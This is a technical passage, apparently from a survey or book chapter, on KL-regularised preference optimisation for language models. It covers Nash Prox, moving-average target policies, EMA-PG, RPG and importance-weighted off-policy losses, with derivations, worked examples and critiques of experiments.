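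Some random choices can also hide errors. With a uniform reference, an unfrozen log-ratio looks the same as a doubled β. If the target equals the policy, its penalty has zero gradient, so the test cannot show whether the term is there. With only two responses, the opponent's identity has no effect on the gradient, so a program that used the wrong opponent would pass. The weights β and β_target should also differ, or swapping them would go unnoticed.

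Steps 2 and 3 both rely on automatic differentiation, so the exact gradient is worth checking by finite differences. This means changing one logit slightly and recomputing the objective with the opponent's probabilities held fixed.

Sampling is a weaker test than enumeration. With a standard deviation of 0.068 per pair, detecting a missing target penalty in the example at three standard errors takes about 700 pairs. Sampling is still useful as a second check because enumeration does not test the code that generates responses, masks padding and tells the judge which response came first.

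### Matrix games with neural policies

Tiapkin and colleagues first tested the practical algorithm on synthetic games with 100 responses. A random 2 × 2 matrix serves as the prompt and determines all the preference probabilities, which no Bradley–Terry model can fit. The policy is a small neural network, the reference is uniform and β is 0.01. The games are small enough that they could measure the suboptimality directly, and they averaged it over ten random seeds.

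During the first 500 updates, NashMP was no better than Online IPO. From about 1,000 updates it had the lowest suboptimality of all the methods tested, and its lead grew over runs of up to 50,000 updates. Its results also varied less between seeds. Online DPO diverged, and EGPO's two half-steps did not stabilise training. EGPO did converge at the predicted linear rate in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, but those used exact updates and one logit per response. The two findings are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that EGPO's guarantee for tabular policies does not carry over to a neural policy trained with ordinary gradient steps.

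Longer runs worked better with a smaller target update rate κ, which Tiapkin and colleagues explain as a trade-off between the number of proximal steps and the accuracy of each. Their best schedule was κ = 10/(k + 10) at update k, so the target averages over a window that lengthens during training. After 10,000 updates, the window covers roughly the last 1,000.

### Fine-tuning Gemma

The language-model experiment started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B model, which also served as the reference. Each method trained on 60,000 prompts for one epoch, about 467 updates, with responses of up to 256 tokens. A 2-billion-parameter preference model supplied the training signal. A separate 9-billion-parameter model judged the final policies on 5,000 test prompts.

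| Opponent | β of opponent | NashMP win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | | 87.2% ± 0.8 |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.25 | 0.0001 | 64.0% ± 1.2 |
| Online DPO | 0.001 | 56.1% ± 1.2 |
| Same loss without the target penalty | 0.001 | 53.8% ± 1.2 |
| Online IPO | 0.0001 | 52.9% ± 1.2 |

The margins are three standard errors, so all five wins are statistically significant for these policies. The margins reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs.

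Evaluation used a larger judge than training did, which protects against a policy that only exploits quirks of the smaller one. But both judges learned from the same preference data by the same method, so they may share errors. Tiapkin and colleagues also used the larger judge to choose each method's settings, by win rate against the supervised model. Their search covered 18 combinations for NashMP, 12 for Nash-MD and 6 for each of the others, which gave NashMP more chances to do well with that judge.

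The comparison with the version without a target penalty is the most informative, since the loss is otherwise the same. The paper says that the target penalty is the only difference, but NashMP used β = 0.0001 and the version without it used β = 0.001. With η = 0.1, NashMP had β_target = 0.001, so the total penalty weight was about the same in both runs, but NashMP placed most of it on the moving target. The 53.8% could come partly from a weaker pull towards the supervised model. The tie between Online IPO and the version without a target suggests that this effect was small, because their expected gradients are the same, up to scale, when β is the same, and their values of β differed by a factor of ten. NashMP's win over Online IPO, which used the same β, also supports a modest benefit from the target.

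Changing the update rate κ had an effect of similar size. The policy with κ = 0.1 beat the one with κ = 0.5 in 53.4% of comparisons and the one with κ = 0.01 in 51.5%, both with a margin of 1.2 points. At a rate of 0.5, the target follows the policy so closely that using it is little different from having no target.

At β = 0.0001, the theorem allows η up to 0.0002, but the experiment used a value 500 times larger. Tiapkin and colleagues report that a value near the theoretical one kept the policy too close to its starting point, which would be expected with a β_target of at least 0.5. Even with exact updates at the theoretical setting, the bound on KL(π★‖π_K) would take about 42,600 iterations to fall below 1. The experiment therefore tests a moving anchor in a short training run and provides little evidence about linear convergence.

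The target requires memory for another copy of the model but adds little computation. A full cycle of training and evaluation took about 9.5 hours on eight A100 processors for NashMP and most of the other methods, and about 24 hours for Nash-MD.

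## Nash Prox: a squared loss with a moving-average target policy

The language-model version of Nash Mirror Prox omits the half-steps that its convergence theorem covers. In the current version of their paper, Tiapkin and colleagues start from a theory that allows ordinary gradient steps on a policy's parameters, replace the unsquared surrogate with a squared loss like that of Online IPO, and call the result Nash Prox. The new loss has the same average gradient as the surrogate, up to scale, but is harder to implement incorrectly.

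### A sequence of easier games

The theory rests on the proximal-point method, which Nash Mirror Prox approximates and which dates from work by Martinet in 1970 and Rockafellar in 1976. The method solves a hard problem through a series of easier ones, each with an added penalty for moving away from the previous solution. In a preference game both players pay this penalty. Outer step k + 1 finds the equilibrium of the game with payoff

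P_β(π ≻ μ) − β_target KL(π‖π_k) + β_target KL(μ‖π_k)

and this equilibrium becomes π_{k+1}. The sequence starts from the reference, so π_0 = π_ref. Unlike in INPO, only the anchor is frozen, and the opponent changes along with the policy.

As in INPO, the added penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, so the sequence can stop only at π★, the equilibrium of the original regularised game. COMAL also solves a series of penalised games, but it discards the old reference each time and so moves towards the unregularised equilibrium.

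### One anchor in place of two

A player in the inner game pays for distance from two policies, the reference and π_k. These two penalties are equivalent to one. For any response y,

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β_target log(π(y)/π_k(y)) = λ log π(y) − β log π_ref(y) − β_target log π_k(y)

with λ = β + β_target. The last two terms are −λ times the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of the anchors. Let Z be the sum of this mean over all responses, and define the mixture

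π̃_k(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/λ) π_k(y)^(β_target/λ) / Z

Averaging over responses from π then gives

β KL(π‖π_ref) + β_target KL(π‖π_k) = λ KL(π‖π̃_k) − λ log Z

Z does not depend on π, so the last term does not affect the game. Each inner game is therefore a regularised preference game with a larger penalty weight and a different reference policy, and every result about Online IPO applies to it.

Nash-MD-PG has to generate text from its geometric mixture, which it can do only approximately. Nash Prox can use the exact mixture because it needs only the difference between the mixture's log-probabilities for two responses, and log Z cancels in that difference.

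### The squared loss and its gradient

In the practical algorithm, a target policy π_target takes the place of π_k. Let

ℓ(y) = (β/λ) log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) + (β_target/λ) log(π_θ(y)/π_target(y))

which is the log-ratio of the policy to the mixed anchor, up to a constant. For a pair of responses and an estimate p of P(y ≻ y'), the loss is

L(θ) = E[(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') − (p − 1/2)/λ)²], with y, y' ∼ sg(π_θ)

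This is the Online IPO loss with λ in place of β and the mixture in place of the reference. The two weights in ℓ add up to one, so ∇ℓ(y) is still the score function s(y), and the derivation for Online IPO carries over. It gives −4/λ times the gradient of the win probability minus λ times the divergence from the mixture. Splitting that penalty back into its two parts gives

∇L = −(4/λ) ∇[P(π_θ ≻ sg(π_θ)) − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − β_target KL(π_θ‖π_target)]

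so descending the loss climbs the payoff of the doubly penalised game. The enumeration test described for the unsquared surrogate works here too, with a factor of −4/λ instead of −2.

For each individual pair, the gradient of the squared loss is 2/λ times the gradient of that surrogate with the baseline suggested earlier. The baseline reduces noise by subtracting the other response's penalty weight.

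The stop-gradients also become simpler. The unsquared surrogate needs a stop-gradient on both log-ratios, but in the squared loss the log-ratios must stay differentiable because they are the only part that depends on θ. Freezing them leaves the loss with no gradient, and PyTorch raises an error on the backward pass.

As with the surrogate, the code raises no error if the target is only a second name for the model, but the loss becomes (β/λ)² times the Online IPO loss. With β_target = 10β, this divides the gradient by 121. An optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam, cancels most of this reduction, so the program would run Online IPO while appearing to run Nash Prox.

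### The path in the two-response example

Let β = β_target = 0.1, so λ = 0.2, and let both the policy and the target start at the uniform reference. Response a is ahead of response b by 0.2 against any opponent, so for a pair in which y is a and y' is b, the average value of (p − 1/2)/λ is 0.2/0.2 = 1. The difference of log-ratios is

ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) = θ/2 + (θ − θ_target)/2 = θ − θ_target/2

The loss is smallest at θ = 1 + θ_target/2. If each outer step runs to this minimum and then copies the policy into the target, the logit goes through these values:

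| Outer step | Logit | π(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.852 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.881 |

The limit is 0.2/β, the same as without a target. The target changes only the path to that limit. The path is slower here, because without the target penalty a single exact step would reach 2.

The benefit appears only when preferences are cyclic. In the cycle of three raters with a uniform reference, an exact outer step multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by

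β_target / √(λ² + 1/108)

The 1/108 comes from the rotation that the preferences cause. Rotation increases the deviation in online mirror descent, but here it makes the factor smaller, so the step converges for any positive β and β_target.

### Convergence of the outer steps

For exact outer steps, Tiapkin and colleagues derive convergence from one inequality. The cost that π_{k+1} minimises, playing against itself as the opponent, has curvature λ. The equilibrium π★ must therefore cost at least λ KL(π★‖π_{k+1}) more against that opponent. But π★ has no disadvantage in the original game, since no policy beats it, so the extra cost can only come from the target penalty. That penalty is at most β_target KL(π★‖π_k), and hence

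KL(π★‖π_{k+1}) ≤ (β_target/λ) KL(π★‖π_k)

The factor is 1/(1 + η), where η = β/β_target. This requires no condition on β_target, whereas the proof for Nash Mirror Prox requires β_target ≥ 1/2 to absorb the error in its predicted opponent.

A real inner loop stops before it reaches the exact solution. At the solution, the derivative of the player's cost with respect to π(y) is the same for every response. Half the gap between the largest and the smallest of these derivatives therefore measures how far the inner loop still has to go. If the square of this residual, averaged over prompts, is at most ε after every outer step, then

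KL(π★‖π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π★‖π_0) + 2ε/β²

The rate is about half that of exact steps, and the error settles at a floor instead of falling to zero.

These guarantees allow much larger errors than those for Nash Mirror Prox. At β = β_target = 0.1, guaranteeing a final suboptimality of 0.01 requires a residual of about 0.002. This means the log-probability of every response must be within about 0.01 of its value under the policy's own best response in the inner game, up to a constant shared by all responses. The Nash Mirror Prox bound requires an accuracy of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the same result, although it measures the error from the exact half-step.

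Even so, the residual is a demanding measure for text, because a policy can be nearly optimal in the inner game and still give a very rare response a log-probability that is wrong by 5. That error carries over to the next anchor. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore also assume that a small gradient with respect to the parameters implies a small residual. This holds for a table of logits, but with a constant that grows as the inverse square of the smallest probability in the reference.

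### How the target penalty removes the lower bound on β

The theorem for self-play policy gradients, and so for Online IPO, requires βm ≥ G², so that the opponent does not change faster than the policy improves against it. In the inner game the condition becomes λm ≥ G². Since λ includes β_target, a large enough β_target satisfies this condition for any β without changing the equilibrium.

The combined theorem covers any β up to 1. With high probability, the final policy has suboptimality of order ε, plus the error ε_PL from the limits of the policy class. The required numbers of updates and comparisons grow with 1/ε at the same rates as for self-play alone.

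The extra stability requires more outer steps. A heavier anchor makes each inner game easier to solve but allows less progress per outer step, since each step multiplies the error bound by β_target/(β + β_target). In rock-paper-scissors, λm ≥ G² requires λ to be at least 1.2. At β = 0.01, halving the bound then takes about 84 outer steps, even when each step is exact. In the theorem, the number of outer steps is constant up to logarithms in ε, but that constant grows as β shrinks.

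The constants in the proof are much worse. For a table of logits, the proven lower bound on m contains a factor of about exp(−6/β), so the required λ grows roughly as exp(3/β). With three responses, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the proof requires a β_target of about 3 × 10¹³. The theorem therefore removes the lower bound on β in principle, but it doesn't help in choosing β_target.

For more general policies, λ only has to reach a fixed level that depends on the largest norm of the score function s(y) and the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which is the average of s(y)s(y)ᵀ. This matrix measures how sensitive the policy is to parameter changes in each direction. The proof assumes that its smallest eigenvalue is positive, so every change in the parameters changes the policy.

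The language-model experiment uses LoRA adapters, which violate this assumption. An adapter is a product of two small matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

### Copying the target or averaging it

The theorems cover a two-loop algorithm in which the inner loop takes T gradient steps against a fixed anchor and the outer loop then copies the policy into the anchor. Nash Prox instead updates the anchor as a moving average with rate κ, like the practical version of Nash Mirror Prox. In both methods, about 1/κ gradient steps correspond to one outer step.

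Tiapkin and colleagues adopt the moving average because it is common in deep reinforcement learning, where it also keeps training targets stable. The convergence theorems don't apply to this version, because the anchor moves before the inner game is solved.

A small game shows what the moving average can do near an equilibrium. Take rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, one logit per response and exact gradient steps of size 1 on the payoff. A deviation of the logits from equilibrium has two dimensions, so complex numbers d and e can represent the deviations of the policy and the target. Their updates are

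d ← (1 − λ/3 + i/√108) d + (β_target/3) e

e ← (1 − κ)e + κd

where the second line uses the new d. At β = 0.01 and β_target = 0.1, the larger of the two eigenvalues gives the long-run change per update:

| κ | Factor per update |
|---|---|
| 1 (target equals policy) | 1.0013 |
| 0.5 | 1.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.989 |
| 0.03 | 0.971 |
| 0.01 | 0.991 |
| 0.001 | 0.9991 |

Without a lagging target, the policy spirals slowly outwards, and it still does with κ = 0.5 because the target follows it too closely. With κ = 0.03, the deviation shrinks by 3% per update. With smaller κ, the policy is stable but converges more slowly because the target takes longer to catch up. A moving average can therefore stabilise self-play here without separate inner and outer loops, although this calculation does not cover neural networks, sampling noise or starting points far from equilibrium.

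In the same game, hard copying shrinks deviations faster than the moving average when the inner loop nearly solves its game, but more slowly when the loop is too short to make much progress. Copying the target every 100 updates shrinks a deviation to 0.31 of its size over those updates, against 0.40 for a moving average with κ = 0.01. Copying every 10 updates shrinks it to 0.97 of its size over those 10 updates, against 0.89 for κ = 0.1.

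In larger games with neural policies, Tiapkin and colleagues compared the moving average with a hard copy for update periods of 10, 100 and 1,000, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Overall, the moving average gave lower suboptimality. Noise may explain part of the difference, because a hard copy keeps any error from the latest batches, while an average smooths it out.

They again recommend reducing κ during training, with κ_t = 1/(ct + 1) at update t. This schedule performed about as well as the best constant κ and was less sensitive to its setting.

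Tiapkin and colleagues estimate that the schedule amounts to about 1/c outer steps. Summing κ_t over N updates gives a larger number, (1/c) log(cN + 1). For c = 0.3 and N = 10,000, that is about 27 outer steps instead of 3. The sum has no upper limit, so the target never stops moving. If the schedule fell as 1/t², the target would eventually stop short of the policy and act as a second permanent reference.

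### Experiments on games

The main synthetic test uses the 100-response games from the Nash Mirror Prox experiments, again with β = 0.01. The policy is a neural network with 128 hidden units per layer. Tiapkin and colleagues tuned the learning rate of every method over five values and averaged the suboptimality over 25 random seeds. With β_target = 0.1 and c = 0.3, Nash Prox outperformed Online IPO, Online DPO, EGPO and Nash-MD over 10,000 updates.

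A smaller test used rock-paper-scissors, with a reference policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 11/18, 1/3 and 1/18. Nash Prox and EGPO followed steadier paths than Online IPO. EGPO's two half-steps worked better early in training, while Nash Prox's moving anchor worked better later.

Suboptimality rose and fell during training for all three methods, including Nash Prox. This weakens the paper's argument that the same unevenness in Online IPO is evidence that its current policy cannot converge at small β. The scheme that Nash Prox approximates does converge at small β, so uneven progress does not rule out convergence of the last policy.

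### Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model

For the language-model test, Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on instructions and used the result as both the starting point and the reference policy. They then trained LoRA adapters with each method for one epoch on about 80,200 prompts, or roughly 2,505 updates, with responses of up to 256 tokens. A 2-billion-parameter preference model compared the responses during training. For the final evaluation, a separate 27-billion-parameter Gemma model chose the better of two responses.

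| Method | β | β_target | Learning rate | Win rate against supervised model | Nash Prox's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 0.01 | | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 93.3% | 53.4% |
| Online IPO | 0.01 | | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 93.6% | 56.3% |
| Nash Prox | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.3% | |

Tiapkin and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and dropped the comparison if the judge's choice changed with the order, which removed about 40% of comparisons. This is a reasonable defence against a judge that favours whichever response comes first, but it enlarges the winning margins. If the dropped comparisons were counted as ties and made up 40% of each match, Nash Prox would score 53.8% against Online IPO and 52.0% against Online DPO.

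The paper reports 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points for both wins. By its formula, a margin that small needs about 13,000 consistent judgements. If each of the roughly 4,220 validation prompts supplied one comparison, removing the inconsistent judgements would leave only about 2,500, and the margin would be 3.9 points. The interval for the win over Online DPO would then include a tie. But the formula is conservative, and the standard error with 2,500 judgements is about 1 point, so chance in the choice of prompts is still unlikely to explain either win.

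It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the target. The paper describes the target penalty as the main difference between Nash Prox and Online IPO, but the two runs also differ by a factor of ten in β and about three in learning rate. Their total penalty weights are almost the same, 0.011 and 0.01, but Nash Prox places most of its weight on a target that moves away from the supervised model. A weaker permanent pull towards that model could account for some of the 56.3%.

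The search over settings is some evidence against this explanation. Online IPO could also have used β = 0.001, but it did better against the supervised model with 0.01. A weaker reference penalty helped only with a target, which is how the target is supposed to work. But the search tried 27 combinations for Nash Prox and 9 for each rival, and it ranked them with the same judge that decided the final comparison.

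The test omits Nash-MD and EGPO because Tiapkin and colleagues estimate that each would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Nash-MD is slow mainly because it samples from the mixture, while the available EGPO program repeatedly moves the optimiser's data on and off the GPU. A Nash Prox run takes about 11 hours on two A100s, with a third A100 for the preference model. The target policy adds little to this, because it needs no gradients and differs from the reference only in its adapters. The results therefore support Nash Prox as an improvement on the simpler losses that needs little extra compute, but they do not show that it is the best method for finding the equilibrium.

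### A moving anchor with scalar rewards

EMA Policy Gradient (EMA-PG), which Zhang and Ba proposed in February 2026, also penalises divergence from a moving average of the policy. It is meant for tasks with scalar rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers, so it has no opponent. It modifies GRPO, which has one KL penalty towards a fixed reference. EMA-PG replaces that reference with the moving average, whereas Nash Prox keeps the fixed reference and uses the moving average as well.

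The replacement changes where training ends. Suppose that in the two-response example a earns a reward 0.2 higher than b, and β_target = 0.1. With exact steps and hard copying, the policy follows the same path as under COMAL, and the probability of a approaches 1 because no permanent penalty keeps the policy near the original model. EMA-PG thus slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move from that model. This matters less when the reward comes from checking an answer than when it comes from a learned judge with exploitable errors.

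Zhang and Ba analyse the gap between the policy's parameters and the anchor's. They assume that the reward gradient and the Fisher matrix change very slowly. Let α be the learning rate, g the reward gradient along one eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, and f the corresponding eigenvalue. In the notation used here, each update multiplies the old gap in that direction by 1 − κ − αβ_target f and adds αg. The gap therefore settles at

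αg / (κ + αβ_target f)

and the policy keeps moving at κ/(κ + αβ_target f) times the speed it would have without a penalty. The brake is strongest in directions that change the policy most. With a fixed anchor, κ is zero and the policy eventually stops.

The gap stays bounded if αβ_target f is below 2 − κ for the largest eigenvalue, and it settles without oscillating if the product is at most 1 − κ. This condition does not ensure stability in a preference game, because the gradient rotates as the policy and its opponent move. In the rock-paper-scissors calculation, αβ_target f is only 0.033, but the policy still spirals outwards when the target follows it too closely.

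The mathematics experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 40,000 problems. EMA-PG was more accurate than GRPO on all six test sets, raising the average from 50.3% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench and from 40.0% to 44.6% on the 2024 AIME competition. The model trained with EMA-PG also solved more problems when allowed 16 attempts, so single-attempt accuracy improved without a loss of variety.

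Zhang and Ba's headline result is a 35.6% relative improvement over GRPO on the search-engine task. About a third of the gain comes from the moving anchor, and the rest comes from their other change, which calculates the KL penalty exactly for the most likely tokens. Average accuracy rose from 31.2% with GRPO to 34.8% with the moving anchor alone, and to 42.3% with both changes.

EMA-PG's best setting updated the anchor every 10 steps, with a weight of 0.99 on its old value, so the anchor averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. This setting beat a fixed anchor with the same KL estimate. EMA-PG needs no more memory than GRPO because it stores the moving average in place of the fixed reference.

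## Losses on samples from an older policy

The losses of Online IPO, Nash Mirror Prox and Nash Prox assume that the responses in a batch come from the policy being differentiated. This is true for the first gradient step on a batch. Generating text is slow, so many programs take several steps on each batch, and others generate text on separate machines with a copy of the model that is some updates behind. The responses then come from an older policy, π_old, and averages over them no longer have the properties that the derivations used. A program can correct the averages with importance weights, or it can use a loss whose minimum does not depend on which policy generated the samples. The second option works fully only when each response has a fixed reward.

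### What changes after one step

In the two-response example, suppose the batch was sampled from π_old, with π_old(a) = 0.7, while the current policy has π(a) = 0.8. The score function is still 0.2 for a and −0.8 for b. Its average is zero under the current policy but 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.1 under π_old.

The identities that Tang and Munos give for the KL estimates rely on samples from the current policy, so they do not hold here. The k2 loss has an average gradient of 0.7 × 0.094 + 0.3 × 0.733 = 0.286, but the correct value is 0.2218. The k1 loss had an average gradient of zero on samples from the current policy, but its average gradient is now −0.1. In general, this gradient equals that of −KL(π_old‖π_θ), so minimising the k1 loss pushes the policy away from π_old and, in this example, also away from the reference.

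A baseline also changes the expected gradient when samples from π_old are left unweighted. Against π_old, response a wins with probability 0.56 and b with probability 0.36, and the true gradient of the win probability is 0.032. The unweighted samples give −0.008 without a baseline, which has the wrong sign, and 0.042 with a baseline of 1/2.

The standard correction multiplies each sample by the importance weight

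w(y) = π_θ(y)/π_old(y)

which is 1.143 for a and 0.667 for b. Since π_old(y)w(y) = π_θ(y), a weighted average over old samples equals an average over the current policy. The k2 gradient returns to 0.8 × 0.094 + 0.2 × 0.733 = 0.2218.

The weight depends on θ, so a programmer also has to decide whether to freeze it. The right choice depends on the estimator:

| Loss term | No weight | Frozen weight, sg(w) | Differentiable weight, w |
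|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.100 | 0 | 0.2218 |
| k2 | 0.286 | 0.2218 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.413 | 0.3 | 0.2218 |

Leaving the importance weight w = π_θ/π_old differentiable adds the sampling term to the gradient. As shown earlier, k1 and k3 need this term, but k2 does not. If π_old is a frozen copy of the current policy, w is the factor π_θ/sg(π_θ) from DiCE.

GRPO differentiates k3 without a weight, which corresponds to 0.413 in the table. In their paper on KL-regularised policy gradients for reasoning, Zhang and colleagues propose correcting this by multiplying k3 by each token's differentiable weight.

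### Regularised policy gradients

Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed INPO) call their framework Regularized Policy Gradient, or RPG. It maximises an expected reward R minus a KL penalty, using samples from π_old. The penalty is towards π_old itself, so in the terms used here π_old is both the sampler and the target policy. They derive a loss for each direction of the divergence, in a normalised and an unnormalised form:

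| Penalty | Differentiable loss, y ∼ π_old | Weight on the score function |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π_θ‖π_old) | −wR + β_target w log w | w(R − β_target(log w + 1)) |
| The same, unnormalised | −wR + β_target(w log w − w) | w(R − β_target log w) |
| KL(π_old‖π_θ) | −wR − β_target log π_θ | wR + β_target |
| The same, unnormalised | −wR + β_target(w − log w − 1) | wR − β_target(w − 1) |

Each row also has a stop-gradient version, −sg(weight) · log π_θ(y), where the weight is the entry in the last column. Proposition 4.1 of the paper states that this version has the same gradient as the original objective, up to the sign needed for minimising. The proof writes the objective as an average over π_old, which does not depend on θ, so the gradient can be taken inside the average. The product rule, with ∇w = w∇log π_θ and ∇log w = ∇log π_θ, then gives the last column as the weight on ∇log π_θ, the same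 weight as in the stop-gradient version.

The two versions have the same gradient for every response, not only on average, so without clipping they give an optimiser identical updates. Their values and second derivatives differ.

The stop-gradient has to cover w as well as the reward and the log-ratio. If gradients flow through w, the reward part of the loss has the derivative −wR(1 + log π_θ(y))∇log π_θ(y). For a text response with a log-probability of −200, this multiplies the update by −199, so training pushes the policy away from rewarded responses.

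The unnormalised forms add a sum that is zero for language models, so the normalised and unnormalised losses have the same average gradient but differ in noise. When w = 1, the normalised penalty on KL(π_old‖π_θ) still adds β_target ∇log π_θ(y) to the gradient for each sample, which averages to zero. The unnormalised penalty adds nothing, because its extra term acts as a baseline.

Using π_old as the anchor saves memory, because the program can store π_old's log-probabilities with the batch and needs only the model being trained during the update. But RPG periodically copies the current policy into π_old, so no permanent penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the original model, as with EMA-PG. To penalise drift from a fixed reference π_ref as well, a program can subtract β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) from R inside the frozen weight w(R − β_target log w).

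### Long responses and clipping

The weight w of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, and it varies more as responses get longer. Suppose each token is an independent choice between two options, and the probability of one option has risen from 0.70 to 0.71. The average of w² under π_old is then 1.0005 for one token, 1.61 for 1,000 tokens and 117 for 10,000. As a rule of thumb, dividing the batch size by this average gives the number of unweighted samples that carry the same information. A batch of 512 responses is therefore equivalent to about 318 unweighted samples at 1,000 tokens per response and about 4 at 10,000.

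Many implementations therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. This keeps the variance low, but the contexts still follow π_old's distribution. Shah and colleagues note that token weights can give an unbiased gradient for the token-level penalty but not for the divergence between whole responses. They add that, in practice, implementations apply token weights when the penalty is in the reward and no weight when it is in the loss.

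Clipping limits the remaining variance but adds bias. RPG uses the clipping rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a range for w from 0.8 to 1.28. The advantage is the reward minus both a baseline and the KL penalty. A response contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and w is above 1.28, or if its advantage is negative and w is below 0.8. RPG also drops a response with a negative advantage if w exceeds a larger limit, since one such response could otherwise dominate the batch.

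In the two-response example, b has w = 0.667 and an advantage of −0.14 against π_old, so clipping removes it. Response a still contributes 0.8 × 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.0096, so the estimate of the win probability's gradient falls from 0.032 to 0.0096. This bias slows the policy once it has moved away from π_old, as intended, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the stated objective.

Clipping also breaks the equivalence in Proposition 4.1. A clipped response still contributes a small gradient through the log w inside the advantage in the differentiable version, but none in the frozen version.

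### RPG's results on mathematics

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on 13,900 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem and β_target = 0.0001. They compared RPG with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit and filters out problems that are too easy or too hard. The scores are average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem in the AIME competitions, with a context of 8,000 tokens. The RPG rows use the unnormalised losses.

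| Method | AIME 2024, final | AIME 2024, best | AIME 2025, final | AIME 2025, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 44.0% | 33.5% | 40.6% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 57.4% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Differentiable, KL(π_old‖π_θ) | 59.4% | 61.8% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Differentiable, KL(π_θ‖π_old) | 45.4% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| Frozen weight, KL(π_old‖π_θ) | 59.1% | 59.6% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Frozen weight, KL(π_θ‖π_old) | 57.1% | 57.8% | 50.7% | 52.1% |

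The differentiable loss with KL(π_θ‖π_old) has a final score on AIME 2025 above its best score, so one entry must be a misprint. The paper's headline figure of 52% is the best score of the frozen version in the last row, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model.

RPG clearly beat GRPO here, and most versions beat DAPO, but the advantage varied by test. With a 4,000-token context, the frozen version with KL(π_θ‖π_old) finished six points ahead of DAPO on AIME 2025, but DAPO had the highest final score on OlympiadBench, at 51.6% against 46.7%.

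The corrected KL term probably explains little of the gain. For a token whose ratio lies inside the clipping range, |log w| is at most 0.25, so the KL penalty changes the token's advantage by at most 0.000025. The reward for a correct answer is of order one. RPG also used DAPO's problem filtering and overlong-answer penalty, so the comparison with GRPO involves several changes at once. The ablations vary the clipping range, the KL penalty weight and how the anchor is updated, but none removes the importance weight from the KL term alone.

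The two versions with KL(π_θ‖π_old) scored 45.4% and 57.1% on AIME 2024. This gap is also hard to attribute to the losses, since their gradients are the same wherever clipping is inactive. Differences in clipping or ordinary variation between runs are more likely causes.

### Weights for a pair of responses

RPG weights single responses, but a preference loss compares two. Let y and y' be sampled from π_old, and let s(y) be the score function. The weights needed depend on which opponent the policy should learn to beat.

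If the opponent is π_old, as in INPO, y' is already a correct sample from the opponent. Only the response whose probability is being changed needs a weight. Using both responses in turn gives the estimate

(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)(w(y)s(y) − w(y')s(y'))

which averages 2∇P(π_θ ≻ π_old). If the opponent is the current policy, as in Online IPO and Nash Prox, the old sample has to stand in for a current opponent too, and the estimate needs the product of the weights:

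w(y)w(y')(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)(s(y) − s(y'))

This averages 2∇P(π_θ ≻ sg(π_θ)). The KL penalty on a response needs only that response's own weight in either case.

For the squared losses of Online IPO and Nash Prox, multiplying each pair's loss by sg(w(y)w(y')) restores the whole gradient, including the penalties. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, the weights change Online IPO's gradient on the old samples from −0.516 to −0.393, the same as on fresh samples.

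The choice of opponent changes the direction of the update when preferences form a cycle. In the cycle of three raters, suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 under π_old, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 under the current policy. Weighting for the old opponent reinforces y₃, which usually beats y₁, while weighting for the current one reinforces y₂, which usually beats y₃.

The product of weights is also noisier than a single weight. With independent samples, its average square is the square of the single-response average, so 1.61 becomes 2.6 and 117 becomes about 13,600. Using π_old as the opponent gives much lower variance, but the opponent then lags behind the current policy.

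### Squared losses that need no weights

Online IPO's unweighted gradient of −0.516 has the wrong size, but the gradient is zero at the right policy, where the logit is 2. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a general method for scalar rewards, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO).

It rests on a property of the optimal policy for reward r(y) with penalty β KL(π‖π_ref). That policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so the quantity

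R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

is the same for every response. The AGRO loss is half the variance of R(y) over responses from any fixed distribution μ. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if R(y) is constant wherever μ gives positive probability. If μ gives positive probability to every response that the reference can produce, the only policy with zero loss is therefore the optimal one. The distribution μ affects how fast training corrects each response, but not the destination.

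For two independent samples, the gradient estimate is

−β [r(y) − r(y') − β(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'))] (s(y) − s(y'))

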